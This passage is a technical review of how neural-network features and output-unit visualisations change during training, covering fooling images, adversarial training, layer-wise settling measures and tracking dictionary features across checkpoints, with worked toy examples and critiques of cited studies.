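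The first stage gives a picture with two bright pixels, $(1.0, 0.8)$, and the second gives one bright pixel beside a dark one. The second pixel turns dark, even though 4s have more ink there than other digits do, because the unit uses it to cancel variation that the two pixels share. This increases the distance between the class averages from 0.93 to 1.03 standard deviations of the unit's score, so the classes overlap less. Neighbouring pixels in handwriting are strongly correlated, so this cancellation is probably one source of speckle in the pictures of trained digit classifiers.

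Deep networks can't be solved this way, so Refinetti and colleagues trained them on substitutes, which they call clones, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the simplest clone, the images of each class were random draws that matched the average and covariance of the real ones but had no other structure. For about the first 50 updates, a ResNet-18 trained on this clone classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on the real photographs. Clones from two kinds of image generator, which capture more of the higher-order structure, matched training on real photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 updates. The clones stopped matching in the same order in a two-layer network, a vision transformer and a ResNet that had already trained on ImageNet. At 128 images per update, 50 updates is only 6,400 images, which is another reason to save checkpoints often early in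 training.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. One test changed images of one class so that their average and covariance matched those of another class, while altering the pixels as little as possible. A network that relied only on these simple statistics should assign the changed images to the new class. On CIFAR-10, one type of network did so for over 40% of the images after 1,024 updates, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Another test used random images that shared only a class's simple statistics. Accuracy on these rose early in training and later fell, often below the level of guessing.

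This later fall was very small on MNIST. Belrose and colleagues think this is probably because the average and covariance are enough to produce realistic digits. Their random MNIST images are clearly recognisable, while their random CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes. A digit classifier may therefore produce a recognisable picture while it still relies mostly on simple statistics.

Similar results exist for language models. Belrose and colleagues found that models learned to predict well from the frequencies of single words or word pieces first, and from the frequencies of pairs later. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that transformers first learn interactions among a few words and later among more.

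Why this order occurs is less clear. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training itself, suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in our data may happen to be simple. The two-pixel toy shows the frequency effect on its own, because ink in A is no simpler than ink in B but is nine times as common. A researcher could separate the two explanations for digits by retraining with as many crossed 7s as uncrossed ones. If the crossbar then appears in the pictures as early as the other strokes, its late arrival was due to rarity.

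*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that deep networks start by learning an essentially linear classifier. The early output pictures of a deep digit classifier might therefore resemble those of softmax regression. A researcher could easily compare them with $\mu_k - \mu$ at each checkpoint, using cosine similarity. A low similarity wouldn't refute the finding, though, because two classifiers can agree on every digit and still have different pictures.

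### Four kinds of photograph over 23 epochs

Punjabi and Katsaggelos published a series of pictures for output units in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training* (2017). They trained VGG-16, a standard 16-layer convolutional network, to distinguish tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers. They used 1,300 ImageNet photographs per class and kept 400 of the 5,200 for validation. They trained the network once from random weights and once from a version that had already learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a new output layer for the four classes.

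The pictures were made by activation maximisation. The only regularisers were clipping pixels to the normal range and a median filter, applied every four steps, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 5 by 5 square around it. There is one picture per class for each epoch below. Apart from the last pretrained one, these are epochs when validation accuracy improved.

| Epoch | Validation accuracy from random weights | Validation accuracy with pretraining |
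|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 80% | 89% |
| 4 | 83% | |
| 6 | 88% | 91% |
| 7 | | 95% |
| 8 | 89% | 96% |
| 12 | 90% | |
| 13 | 91% | |
| 14 | | 96% |
| 18 | 92% | |
| 20 | | 93% |
| 23 | 93% | |

In the run from random weights, the first pictures were uninformative, even though the network's accuracy was already 60%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. By epoch 4, the frog picture had green lines, the flamingo picture had pink shapes and the hamburger picture had brown ones. The pool table picture was the clearest, with a strong horizontal line that Punjabi and Katsaggelos tentatively link to the edge between the felt and the wooden rail. After epoch 12, accuracy passed 90% and the pictures became more complex, but they still didn't look much like the objects.

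The pretrained network learned faster and produced clearer pictures. By epoch 8, its pictures contained shapes that could be frog eyes, clearer flamingo shapes and more visible hamburger buns. At epoch 14, the pool table picture seemed to show red balls lined up on blue or green felt. Pictures made for comparison from the original 1,000-class network, before any further training, were clearer still, with frog eyes, flamingo necks, pool balls and buns.

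They conclude that a network learns features just complex enough for its task. This is plausible, since green against pink is enough to tell most frogs from most flamingos, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task because the 1,000-class network had also trained on about 1.3 million photographs, and the four-class network on 4,800. Training on all of the photographs with four broad labels would separate the number of classes from the amount of data. The pictures also suggest testing generalisation by converting the validation photographs to grey. If the network trained from random weights relies mainly on colour, its accuracy should fall more than the pretrained network's.

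At epoch 20 of the pretrained run, validation accuracy had dropped to 93% while the training loss was still falling. Frog eyes appeared in the pictures of other classes, most noticeably at the bottom of the flamingo picture, and pink necks appeared in the frog and pool table pictures. Punjabi and Katsaggelos suggest that this mixing of features may show how overfitting makes a network worse at telling classes apart, but they say this idea needs more testing.

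The evidence for this is weak. A drop from 96% to 93% on 400 photographs amounts to about 12 photographs, which is a little under two standard errors if we treat the two figures as independent samples. Most of the other epochs in the series are ones at which accuracy improved, so we also can't tell whether the pictures mixed in the same way at nearby epochs when accuracy was high.

Features can also mix harmlessly. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so frog eyes could appear equally in all four logit pictures without causing any errors. Maximising the difference between the flamingo and frog logits would remove such a shared pattern. If frog eyes remained in that picture, the network would have a real confusion, because frog eyes would raise the flamingo logit relative to the frog logit.

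These results come from one run of each kind, and the two people who judged the pictures knew the classes. Someone who expects a flamingo can easily see one in a pink smear. A fairer test would shuffle the four pictures from an epoch and ask someone who hasn't seen them to match them to the class names. Random guessing would get all four right only one time in 24. Testing other seeds and repeated starts would show whether the mixing at epoch 20 is more than chance.

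### Accurate digit readers with unreadable pictures

Networks trained on digits often don't give clearer pictures than networks trained on photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a version of LeNet with a test error of 0.94%. They searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the one that scores best for each digit. In fewer than 50 rounds, each run found images that looked like static to a person but that LeNet classified as particular digits with at least 99.99% probability.

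Nguyen and colleagues then had the algorithm evolve small networks that compute each pixel's grey level from its position, which favours regular patterns over noise. The resulting images contained strokes, but people still couldn't recognise them as digits. Some patterns made sense once the viewer knew the intended digit. For example, images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The researchers also took images evolved this way for one MNIST network and gave them to a second, which differed only in its random initial weights. The two networks assigned the same digit to 46% of the images, far above the 10% expected from guessing. So the patterns partly reflect something both networks learned from the data, and partly the peculiarities of one network.

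Smaller replications have had similar results. In *TensorFlow Tutorial #13-B*, Pedersen (2016) trained a convolutional network to 98.8% test accuracy, then maximised each output's logit, starting from a nearly uniform grey image. The only regulariser was limiting pixels to between 0 and 1. When the target was the digit 2, a single step changed the network's prediction from 8 to 2, with a probability that rounds to 100%. Some of the ten final pictures somewhat resembled their digits, and others were unrecognisable.

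Pedersen offers three possible reasons: the network may rely on a few pixels that separate the digits instead of learning whole shapes, mislabelled images may have impaired its training, or the optimisation may have stopped at a poor local peak. He suggests 50 runs for each unclear digit to test the third. The first seems the most likely, because the covariance example shows that good weights can look wrong even without bad labels or local peaks. More runs might find a higher activation, but the resulting image needn't look more like a digit.

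A more general reason is that training only constrains what the network does on images like those in the training set. Suppose an image has four pixels, and real digits only have ink in the first two. One unit has weights $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ and another has weights $(2, 1, 3, -3)$. Both units give the same score to any given digit, so they are equally accurate. With norm 1, the first unit's picture is $(0.89, 0.45, 0, 0)$ and the second's is $(0.42, 0.21, 0.63, -0.63)$, which mostly shows the two pixels where digits never have ink.

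The weights 3 and −3 can be left over from the random start, like the weights on the black margins of MNIST. Softmax regression that starts at zero has no such leftovers, so its weights stay a sum of training images. Real images have little fine-grained contrast, so similar noise can also remain inside the strokes.

*My artificial neural networks are not human* (2015), a hobbyist's account of networks with about 98% accuracy, suggests that noise near the edges of the pictures comes from the blank margins of the training images. The hobbyist calls this an after-the-fact explanation, but it fits another observation. The network classified a hand-drawn 2 that reached the edge of the image as a 5 with over 99.9% probability, but correctly classified a smaller 2 in a different style. Ink in the margin would activate pixels whose weights had hardly changed in training. The average of 1,000 noisy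 images for the digit 2 did look faintly like a 2, which would be expected if pixels with little effect stayed random and cancelled out.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this by contrasting two kinds of model. A discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, learns the probability of each label given an image. It divides the space of all images into regions, and the region it assigns to the digit 4 can be far larger than the part that real 4s occupy. A generative model also learns how likely the image itself is, so it could in principle reject static as unlikely.

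Nguyen and colleagues also tried training LeNet to reject static. They added 6,000 fooling images to the training set as an eleventh class and retrained the network, then found new fooling images and added those too. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the algorithm still found unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as digits with 99.99% probability. The same method worked better on ImageNet, where one round of retraining lowered the median probability for new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect this is because their patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

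### Why adversarial training makes the pictures clearer

Adversarial training changes each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the loss, and then trains on the changed image. The training objective becomes

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{loss}(x_n + \delta,\, y_n)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. For a linear unit, the most damaging change lowers the score of a correct image by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Every weight therefore has a cost, whether or not it helps with real digits.

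In the four-pixel example, let a score above zero mean "4". A 4 with full ink in the first two pixels scores 3 with either set of weights, $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ or $(2, 1, 3, -3)$. If $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the worst change lowers the score to 1.43 with the first set and to −0.36 with the second, so the second unit misclassifies the image. The changed image also has nonzero values in the third and fourth pixels, so gradient descent can now shrink their weights, and the noise fades from the picture.

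Adversarial training also changes the weights on correlated pixels. The change needed to move an average image to the boundary between the classes is about half as large with weights $(1.47, -0.53)$ as with weights $(1.0, 0.8)$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, training pushes the weights back towards the difference between the class averages. The picture becomes easier to recognise, but the unit separates ordinary images slightly less well.

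Experiments on deep networks show the same contrast. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, explain that changing an image to raise a class score in a standard convolutional network usually gives a grainy version of the starting image. Santurkar and colleagues had shown earlier that the same procedure in an adversarially trained network gives images that closely resemble the class. Kaur and colleagues also found this resemblance with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to its inputs. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) shows the contrast on CIFAR-10, where large changes that raise a class's probability contain recognisable parts of the class in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 but not in a standard one.

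*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) proposes an explanation that covers all of these methods. It treats real images as lying on a surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible images. If a network responds less to changes that leave this surface than to changes along it, its gradients must lie approximately along the surface, so following them changes an image realistically. In the example, changing the third or fourth pixel moves an image off the surface. In the paper's experiments, this kind of robustness correlated well with how closely a network's gradients matched those of generative models.

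Srinivas and Bordt also distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, and report that the level of robustness affects accuracy and how recognisable the gradients are. In the linear case, weak robustness would leave the speckle, and excessive robustness would turn every picture into a blurred average.

### What a recognisable picture says about generalisation

A network can generalise well to new writers and still have unreadable pictures, as Pedersen's network and LeNet both did. The overfit photograph classifier in the first section had readable pictures despite generalising poorly, though a learned generator helped to make them realistic. Pictures can even become less readable within a single run as generalisation improves. In softmax regression, the blurred average after the first step may be the most recognisable picture in the series, and the later speckle can come with better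 accuracy.

Recognisable pictures are more closely connected to how a network responds to images unlike real ones, but even there they don't prove robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) trained networks against only very small changes to their input. These networks had interpretable features and roughly the test accuracy of standard networks, but not much resistance to adversarial examples. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) draws the same conclusion from earlier work. A small amount of adversarial training seems enough to make the pictures recognisable without making the network very robust.

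For a digit reader, this matters most when new images of handwriting contain things absent from MNIST, such as ink in the margins or grey, textured paper. A network whose pictures are full of speckle may respond strongly to these things, and its accuracy on clean, centred test digits would not reveal this. A researcher can measure the effect by adding faint noise or marginal ink to test digits at each checkpoint and checking whether the speckle in the pictures predicts the errors.

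Individual marks in a picture are often more useful than its overall clarity. For example, the fooling images for 2 have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Many people write a 2 with a flat base, but others finish it with a loop or a curve. If erasing the base from test 2s lowers the logit for 2, and the network also makes more errors on 2s written without a flat base, the network depends on the bar when it classifies unfamiliar handwriting. The same test would be needed for a flat base in a picture that looked like a perfect 2.

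## How internal features form and settle

Unlike an output unit, a hidden unit has no set role when training starts. Its role develops from its random initial weights and the changes training makes to them. In the first layer of a fully connected network, we can watch this happen by displaying the weights as images, without having to optimise an input.

### First-layer weights in a digit reader

A short program in scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* trains a network with one hidden layer of 40 units for eight epochs, then displays the weights of 16 of them. Before training, such an image is pure speckle. Afterwards it has light and dark patches in the middle, where digits have ink. According to scikit-learn, longer training would make the weights look much smoother, and weights that still look unstructured may belong to units that the network never used. The network is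 right about 98.6% of its 21,000 training digits and 95.3% of the other 49,000. (The program splits MNIST at random, so nearly every writer has digits on both sides, and the 95.3% doesn't measure accuracy on new writers.)

The patches are made of training images. Let $v_{kh}$ be the weight from hidden unit $h$ to the output unit for digit $k$, and let $s_{nh}$ be 1 if image $n$ switches the hidden unit on and 0 if it doesn't. With the notation of the previous section, one step of gradient descent on the whole training set is

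$$w_h \leftarrow w_h + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_n s_{nh} \Big( \sum_k v_{kh}\,(y_{nk} - P_{nk}) \Big) x_n$$

At the start every probability is close to 1/10. If every image switches the unit on, the first step adds

$$\frac{\eta}{10} \sum_k v_{kh}\,(\mu_k - \mu)$$

which is a mixture of average digits, in proportions set by the random output weights. Suppose these happen to be 0.3 for the digit 4, −0.2 for the digit 9 and 0 for the rest. The unit then gains a multiple of $0.3\mu_4 - 0.2\mu_9 - 0.1\mu$. In the gap at the top of the 4, let the average grey level be 0.1 among 4s, 0.7 among 9s and 0.4 overall, which gives −0.15. On the stem that both digits share, with levels of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the result is only 0.04. So the gap appears as a dark patch and the stem hardly shows. The unit is on its way to detecting open tops only because its output weights started out that way, and with another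 seed a different unit might take the role, or none.

Later training steps make the unit more selective. Once ink in the gap lowers the unit's activation, many 9s switch it off. Images that switch the unit off don't change its weights, so later updates come mostly from open-topped digits.

The trained weights are therefore the random starting weights plus a weighted sum of training images. A researcher who saved the starting weights can subtract them to see the sum without the leftover noise in the margins, though the subtraction is exact only if training doesn't also shrink the weights. The difference shows what the unit has learned, but the unit's responses also depend on the starting weights.

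### Series from deeper networks

In deeper layers the weights no longer correspond to pixels, so researchers need one of the indirect methods. The best-known series of visualisations made during training is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, for which Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet for 70 epochs. At each of eight checkpoints, they took a random subset of features and applied deconvolution to the training image that activated each feature most strongly.

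In the trained network, layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. The simplest features settled first, with the lower layers taking a few epochs and the upper layers 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recommend training networks until they have fully converged.

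Choosing the features at random guards against cherry-picking, but Zeiler and Fergus judged by eye, on one training run, that a layer had settled. The published series also has no checkpoint between epochs 40 and 64, so a reader can't check the upper end of the range. The training procedure could also have affected the timing. Zeiler and Fergus lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling, and a lower rate can stop features from changing even if they are unfinished. They also scaled down any filter that grew too large, after noticing that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, and this may have helped to keep the first layer stable.

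*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) relies less on visual judgement to track how features form during training. It uses images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and textures, and labels each unit with the concept whose outlines best match the regions where the unit is active. The paper applied this method to AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, trained to recognise scenes. Detectors of objects and parts began to appear in the network's fifth layer after about 10,000 updates, or some 2.6 million images, though one unit detected snowy mountains as early as update 2,446.

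There was no evidence that units moved through the categories in sequence, such as from texture detector to object detector. Some units did change their concept, however. Two detected roads before they came to detect cars and aeroplanes. Cars and roads often appear in the same photograph, so the early picture would have described the unit's images well but been a poor guide to its later role. When the researchers retrained a network from object photographs to scenes, 139 of 256 units kept their concepts. When a unit changed, its old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture; one, for example, went from white dogs to waterfalls. A weakness of the method is that a unit counts as uninterpretable if it responds to something nobody outlined, so a detector can seem to emerge late because its earlier concept had no label.

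Both series follow one kind of training, whereas *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale* compares two and uses synthesised images instead of selected ones. Kuntala, Sharma and colleagues trained a convolutional network with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to give similar outputs for copies of the same photograph and different outputs for copies of different photographs. The researchers ran the training with and without colour jittering, which randomly changes the colours of each copy. A faster, parallel form of activation maximisation let them make more than a million pictures of hidden units over the course of training.

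With jittering, the high-level features kept diversifying throughout training. Without it, the low-level features were more diverse and the high-level ones developed less. A likely reason is that two pieces of the same photograph usually share their colours, so a network can match many pairs by colour alone unless jittering removes that shortcut. Early layers can detect colour, so a network that relies on it has less need for object-like features.

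Some of the extra low-level diversity in this measure could come from colour alone. A red edge and a green edge make two different pictures, even if the units behind them do the same job. Converting the pictures to grey before comparing them would show how much colour contributes. More diverse features also don't necessarily generalise better. Testing that would require comparing both networks on photographs with altered colours at the same checkpoints.

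### Do layers settle from the bottom up?

Some bottom-up order is almost inevitable, because each layer takes its input from the layer below, and an upper layer's responses can't settle while the lower layers are still changing. The claim that layers settle from the bottom up is interesting only if lower layers settle well before upper ones.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gave the main evidence that they do. They describe a unit by its list of activations over a fixed set of images, and a layer by all of its units' lists together. To compare two versions of a layer, they first keep only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each. Then they search for weighted combinations of units, one combination from each version, that correlate as strongly as possible, and repeat this to get a series of correlations $\rho_i$. The similarity is their average:

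$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the sizes of the two versions. Correlations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, for instance, give 0.8. The result stays the same if two units swap roles, which would ruin a series of pictures.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end of training, in a convolutional and a residual network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Layers nearer the input reached their final form earlier, except for the very top layers. They then used this order in what they call freeze training, where the third of ten layers stops learning after 30% of the run, the fourth after 40%, and so on. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. It shows that lower layers can stop learning early without harm, but not that they would have stopped by themselves.

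The similarity measure may make the first layers seem to settle earlier than they do. If a first layer has 784 linear units and its weights lose no information about the 784 pixels, its activations before training are weighted combinations of its activations after training. Every correlation is then 1, so the layer counts as settled before the first update (ignoring the 99% cut), even though its pictures could still change from speckle to strokes. The effect is weaker in real first layers, which have nonlinear units and usually lose some information, but anyone who uses this measure should also report the similarity at update 0.

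Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs, including the untrained network. They used a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each version of a layer, it records in a matrix how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of images. With the two centred matrices written as $K'$ and $L'$,

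$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(K') \cdot \mathrm{vec}(L')}{\|\mathrm{vec}(K')\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(L')\|}$$

CKA is also unaffected when neurons swap roles, but it changes if training stretches some directions more than others, so the linear layer above wouldn't automatically score 1.

Sharon and Dar trained most of their networks for 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, which removes one of the doubts about the older series. The layers changed at the same times in a vision transformer but not in a ResNet-18. In wide enough convolutional networks trained with Adam, once the network had fitted all its training images, the first layer's responses were more similar to those of an untrained network than to those from the earlier epochs with the best test accuracy. This didn't happen with plain stochastic gradient descent. A layer that looks settled at epoch 50 may therefore change again,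 and this could well happen in a digit reader trained with Adam for hundreds of epochs.

*Inside Neural Network Training*, a personal web page with videos of small convolutional networks, tests the idea that layers near the input stabilise first and concludes that it is wrong. In networks of four to six layers, the weight updates in the last layer were often the first to slow down, and those in the first layer were the last.

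However, these networks only had to turn one noisy image into a picture of a black stripe, and a single image doesn't require general low-level features. Small weight updates also don't necessarily mean that features have settled, and weights can move without changing what the network computes. For example, if a unit replaces negative sums with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. The networks were trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. A steady gradient of 0.001 therefore gives about the same step as a steady gradient of 1, and the updates shrink mainly when the gradient keeps changing sign. So the videos show where the gradients became erratic first, which needn't be where the features were finished first.

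A more specific test follows a single property. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed striped patterns at 36 orientations to successive public checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer that learned to match images with text. For each neuron they computed an orientation selectivity index,

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\big|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\, e^{2i\theta_k}\big|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)}$$

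where $\tilde r(\theta_k)$ is the response to orientation $\theta_k$ minus the neuron's lowest response. It is 1 for a neuron that responds above that minimum to only one orientation, and close to 0 for one that favours none.

The shallow layers, which were the most selective, reached their mature selectivity very early in training. Early and middle layers gained selective neurons compared with an untrained network, while deep layers gradually lost theirs. Mohan and colleagues think this agrees with the bottom-up order. They suggest that training could stop for each layer once its selectivity has matured, but they haven't tried this.

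The index is a poor measure of how much orientation matters to a neuron, because it subtracts the lowest response. A neuron whose response varies smoothly between 4.9 and 5.1 gets an index of 0.5, and so does one whose response varies smoothly between 0 and 5. A layer's selectivity could also stop changing while its neurons kept learning about colour or curvature. The same test would be easy to run on a digit-recognition network, using short bars instead of stripes, but the results should include the size of the variation alongside the index.

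Settling has also been defined in terms of compression, in which a layer discards information about the input that it doesn't need to predict the label. In the small networks studied in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lower layers moved first during an early phase, but compression began in the top layers and then reached the lower ones. This order of compression may not hold in other networks, since *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) found hardly any compression by the standard measure in residual networks with 20 to 110 layers.

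| Source | What counts as settled | Order |
|---|---|---|
| *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* | The picture stops changing | Lower layers first |
| Raghu and colleagues | Responses correlate with the layer's final responses | Lower layers first, except at the very top |
| Sharon and Dar | Responses to pairs of images keep the same pattern of similarity | Together in a vision transformer, at different times in a ResNet |
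| *Inside Neural Network Training* | Weight updates become small | Often the last layer first |
| Mohan and colleagues | Orientation selectivity stops changing | Shallow layers first |
| *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* | The layer has discarded unneeded information | Top layers first |

The evidence suggests that in convolutional networks trained on many photographs, the responses of lower layers usually approach their final form earlier than those of higher layers. It doesn't show that this holds for all networks, or for the layers' weights.

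There is also no agreement on the cause. Researchers traditionally believed that shallow layers learn slowly because gradients shrink on their way back from the output. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) contrasts this with a 2023 finding that shallow layers often converge faster because the loss varies more smoothly with their weights. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that some proposed explanations conflict. A shallow layer may stop changing because it has reached its best state, or because too little gradient reaches it once the loss is small.

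When the first layer seems settled at a checkpoint, it may have finished learning or it may have stalled. To find out which, one could freeze every other layer and train the first alone with a larger learning rate. If the loss on held-out images falls a lot, the layer had stopped too early, and the first-layer pictures that no longer changed were showing stalled features rather than finished ones.

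### Choosing what to follow

Following features over training requires knowing which parts of a layer to track. Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, compared single neurons with principal components in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Principal components are directions in a layer's activations. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They computed the components once, from the fully trained network, and projected the activations from every epoch onto them.

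Chen and Bonner found that the components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Components with less variance developed later, and some were still changing in the last epochs. Single neurons did not divide into early and late developers in this way. The pattern persisted when Chen and Bonner added constraints that made neurons with similar functions cluster together. They conclude that components, not neurons, are the natural basis for studying how visual features develop.

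A layer of two neurons shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose the final activations have two independent components, $p_1$ with a variance of 9 and $p_2$ with a variance of 1, and the neurons compute

$$A = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad B = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Suppose that after one epoch $p_1$ is complete and $p_2$ is still absent, so both neurons equal $p_1/\sqrt 2$. Each correlates with its final version at $\sqrt{4.5/5} \approx 0.95$. A researcher who tracks individual neurons sees two nearly finished neurons and no sign that half of the layer's components are missing. If $p_2$ separates 4s from 9s, the pictures of A and B at epoch 1 will look nearly final while the network still confuses the two digits.

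The order of the components could be partly an artefact, though. Suppose both components exist at an early checkpoint, but all the activations are rotated by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, from their final position. The early activations still correlate with the final ones at 0.998 along the first direction, but only at 0.85 along the second, because the rotation mixes a small share of the large component into the small one. If we measure development by this correlation, the second component appears to lag, although both have rotated by the same angle. Computing new components at each checkpoint and comparing them with the final ones would help to distinguish a component that forms late from one that already existed in another direction.

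Single neurons match human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of its scene classifier, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer contained exactly the same information. A network retrained on top of it was about as accurate (51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation). The experiment didn't test principal components, which aren't arbitrary directions, but it does show that a good basis for timing isn't necessarily a good basis for pictures.

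The choice between components and single units should depend on the question. Components are better for learning when a layer begins to distinguish open tops from closed ones, since that distinction may be only a small part of a neuron's response. Single units are a reasonable start for finding a mark that a person can recognise and erase, but Raghu and colleagues give a reason to look beyond them. In one of their networks, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer, and keeping 100 whole units gave lower accuracy than keeping the best 20 directions.

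### Matching dictionary features between checkpoints

A third candidate is the set of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, often called a dictionary. Dictionary features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but dictionaries trained at two checkpoints have no shared numbering, so a researcher must match their features by behaviour.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* does this in two ways. One is to train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint and layer, run the same images through both, and look for the feature in the second dictionary whose activations have the highest rank correlation with those of the original feature. The other is to apply the original dictionary to the new activations and see whether the feature still ranks the images in the same way. That fails if the network has kept the feature but turned its direction, while the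 first way fails if the second dictionary happens not to have learned it. The final score is the higher of the two:

$$r_k = \max\Big(\max_j \rho\big(z_k, z'_j\big),\; \rho\big(z_k, z_k^{\text{fixed}}\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ lists the original feature's activations over the images, $z'_j$ lists the activations of feature $j$ in the new dictionary, and $z_k^{\text{fixed}}$ lists those from applying the old dictionary to the new activations.

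Pairing each old feature with its best match later in training can hide merges. Suppose a digit reader has one feature for loops at the top and another for loops at the bottom, and later training merges them into a feature for any loop. Both old features then have the same best match, so both seem to have survived. Searching from the new feature back to the old ones as well would show that only one of them is its best match.

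Järve, Khajuria and colleagues applied the method to a small vision transformer with 12 layers, trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet. Each dictionary had 960 features and covered one token per image, the extra one that the network uses for its final classification. For every feature, they mapped the score over all layers and a range of epochs, and tracked the average of the layers where the feature was easiest to detect. If a feature is equally detectable in layers 6 and 8 early on and only in layer 5 later, its average moves from 7 to 5, a drift of −2. They use "migration" for a drift of more than one layer.

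This migration happened mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers. Where movement on the map was strongest, features drifted by about 2.5 layers on average, while no more than 4% of features at any point moved deeper. Patterns that only deep layers could express at first therefore often became available in earlier layers. The share of features specific to one class also grew, from 70 of 825 at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300.

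A feature is stable here if it stays near the same layer, which is another meaning of "settled". Deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than shallow ones, the reverse of the usual order. Some features from early layers lasted for most of training without being stable in this sense.

The training recipe may explain part of the reversal, because it used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a coefficient of 0.75. In its usual form, this gives each layer three quarters of the learning rate of the layer above, so the first of 12 layers learns at about 4% of the rate of the last. Shallow layers would then keep changing for longer, regardless of which features they held. Repeating the run with equal learning rates would show whether the decay contributes. The results also come from a single seed, and a feature counts as present wherever its score is more than half of its best score elsewhere.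 Because this threshold is relative, a feature whose best match scores only 0.2 is still traced through the layers.

Features don't need to be matched across checkpoints if all the checkpoints share a dictionary from the start. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of many checkpoints at once. For each input, a feature has one activation shared by all the checkpoints, but it has a separate direction for reconstructing each checkpoint's activations. If the feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the sparsity penalty drives the length of its direction for that checkpoint towards zero. The lengths therefore show how the feature's strength changes over training.

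One study used 32 checkpoints of two Pythia language models. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around update 1,000, and those that respond to more complex patterns tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31 for 100 features). Most features persisted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at update 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before then, so even a feature that never disappears is present in only 66% of them.

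Around update 1,000, the directions of most features turned by almost 90 degrees, and afterwards they kept rotating slowly. If vision networks behave in the same way, visualising a direction from the finished network at an early checkpoint may produce a picture unrelated to the feature's earlier form. A crosscoder supplies the right direction for each checkpoint, but it assumes that a feature is active on the same inputs throughout training. A unit that detects roads first and cars later would probably appear as two features, one that fades and one that grows, with nothing to show that they came from the same unit.

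## Telling memorised examples from general features

A series of pictures would be especially useful if it could show that a network is memorising, or is about to generalise, before test accuracy does. The pictures would have to differ between memorising and generalising networks, they would have to change before accuracy does, and the difference would have to predict failure on new data. Most of the evidence on these claims comes from numbers computed inside networks, not from pictures.

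### Networks that fit random labels

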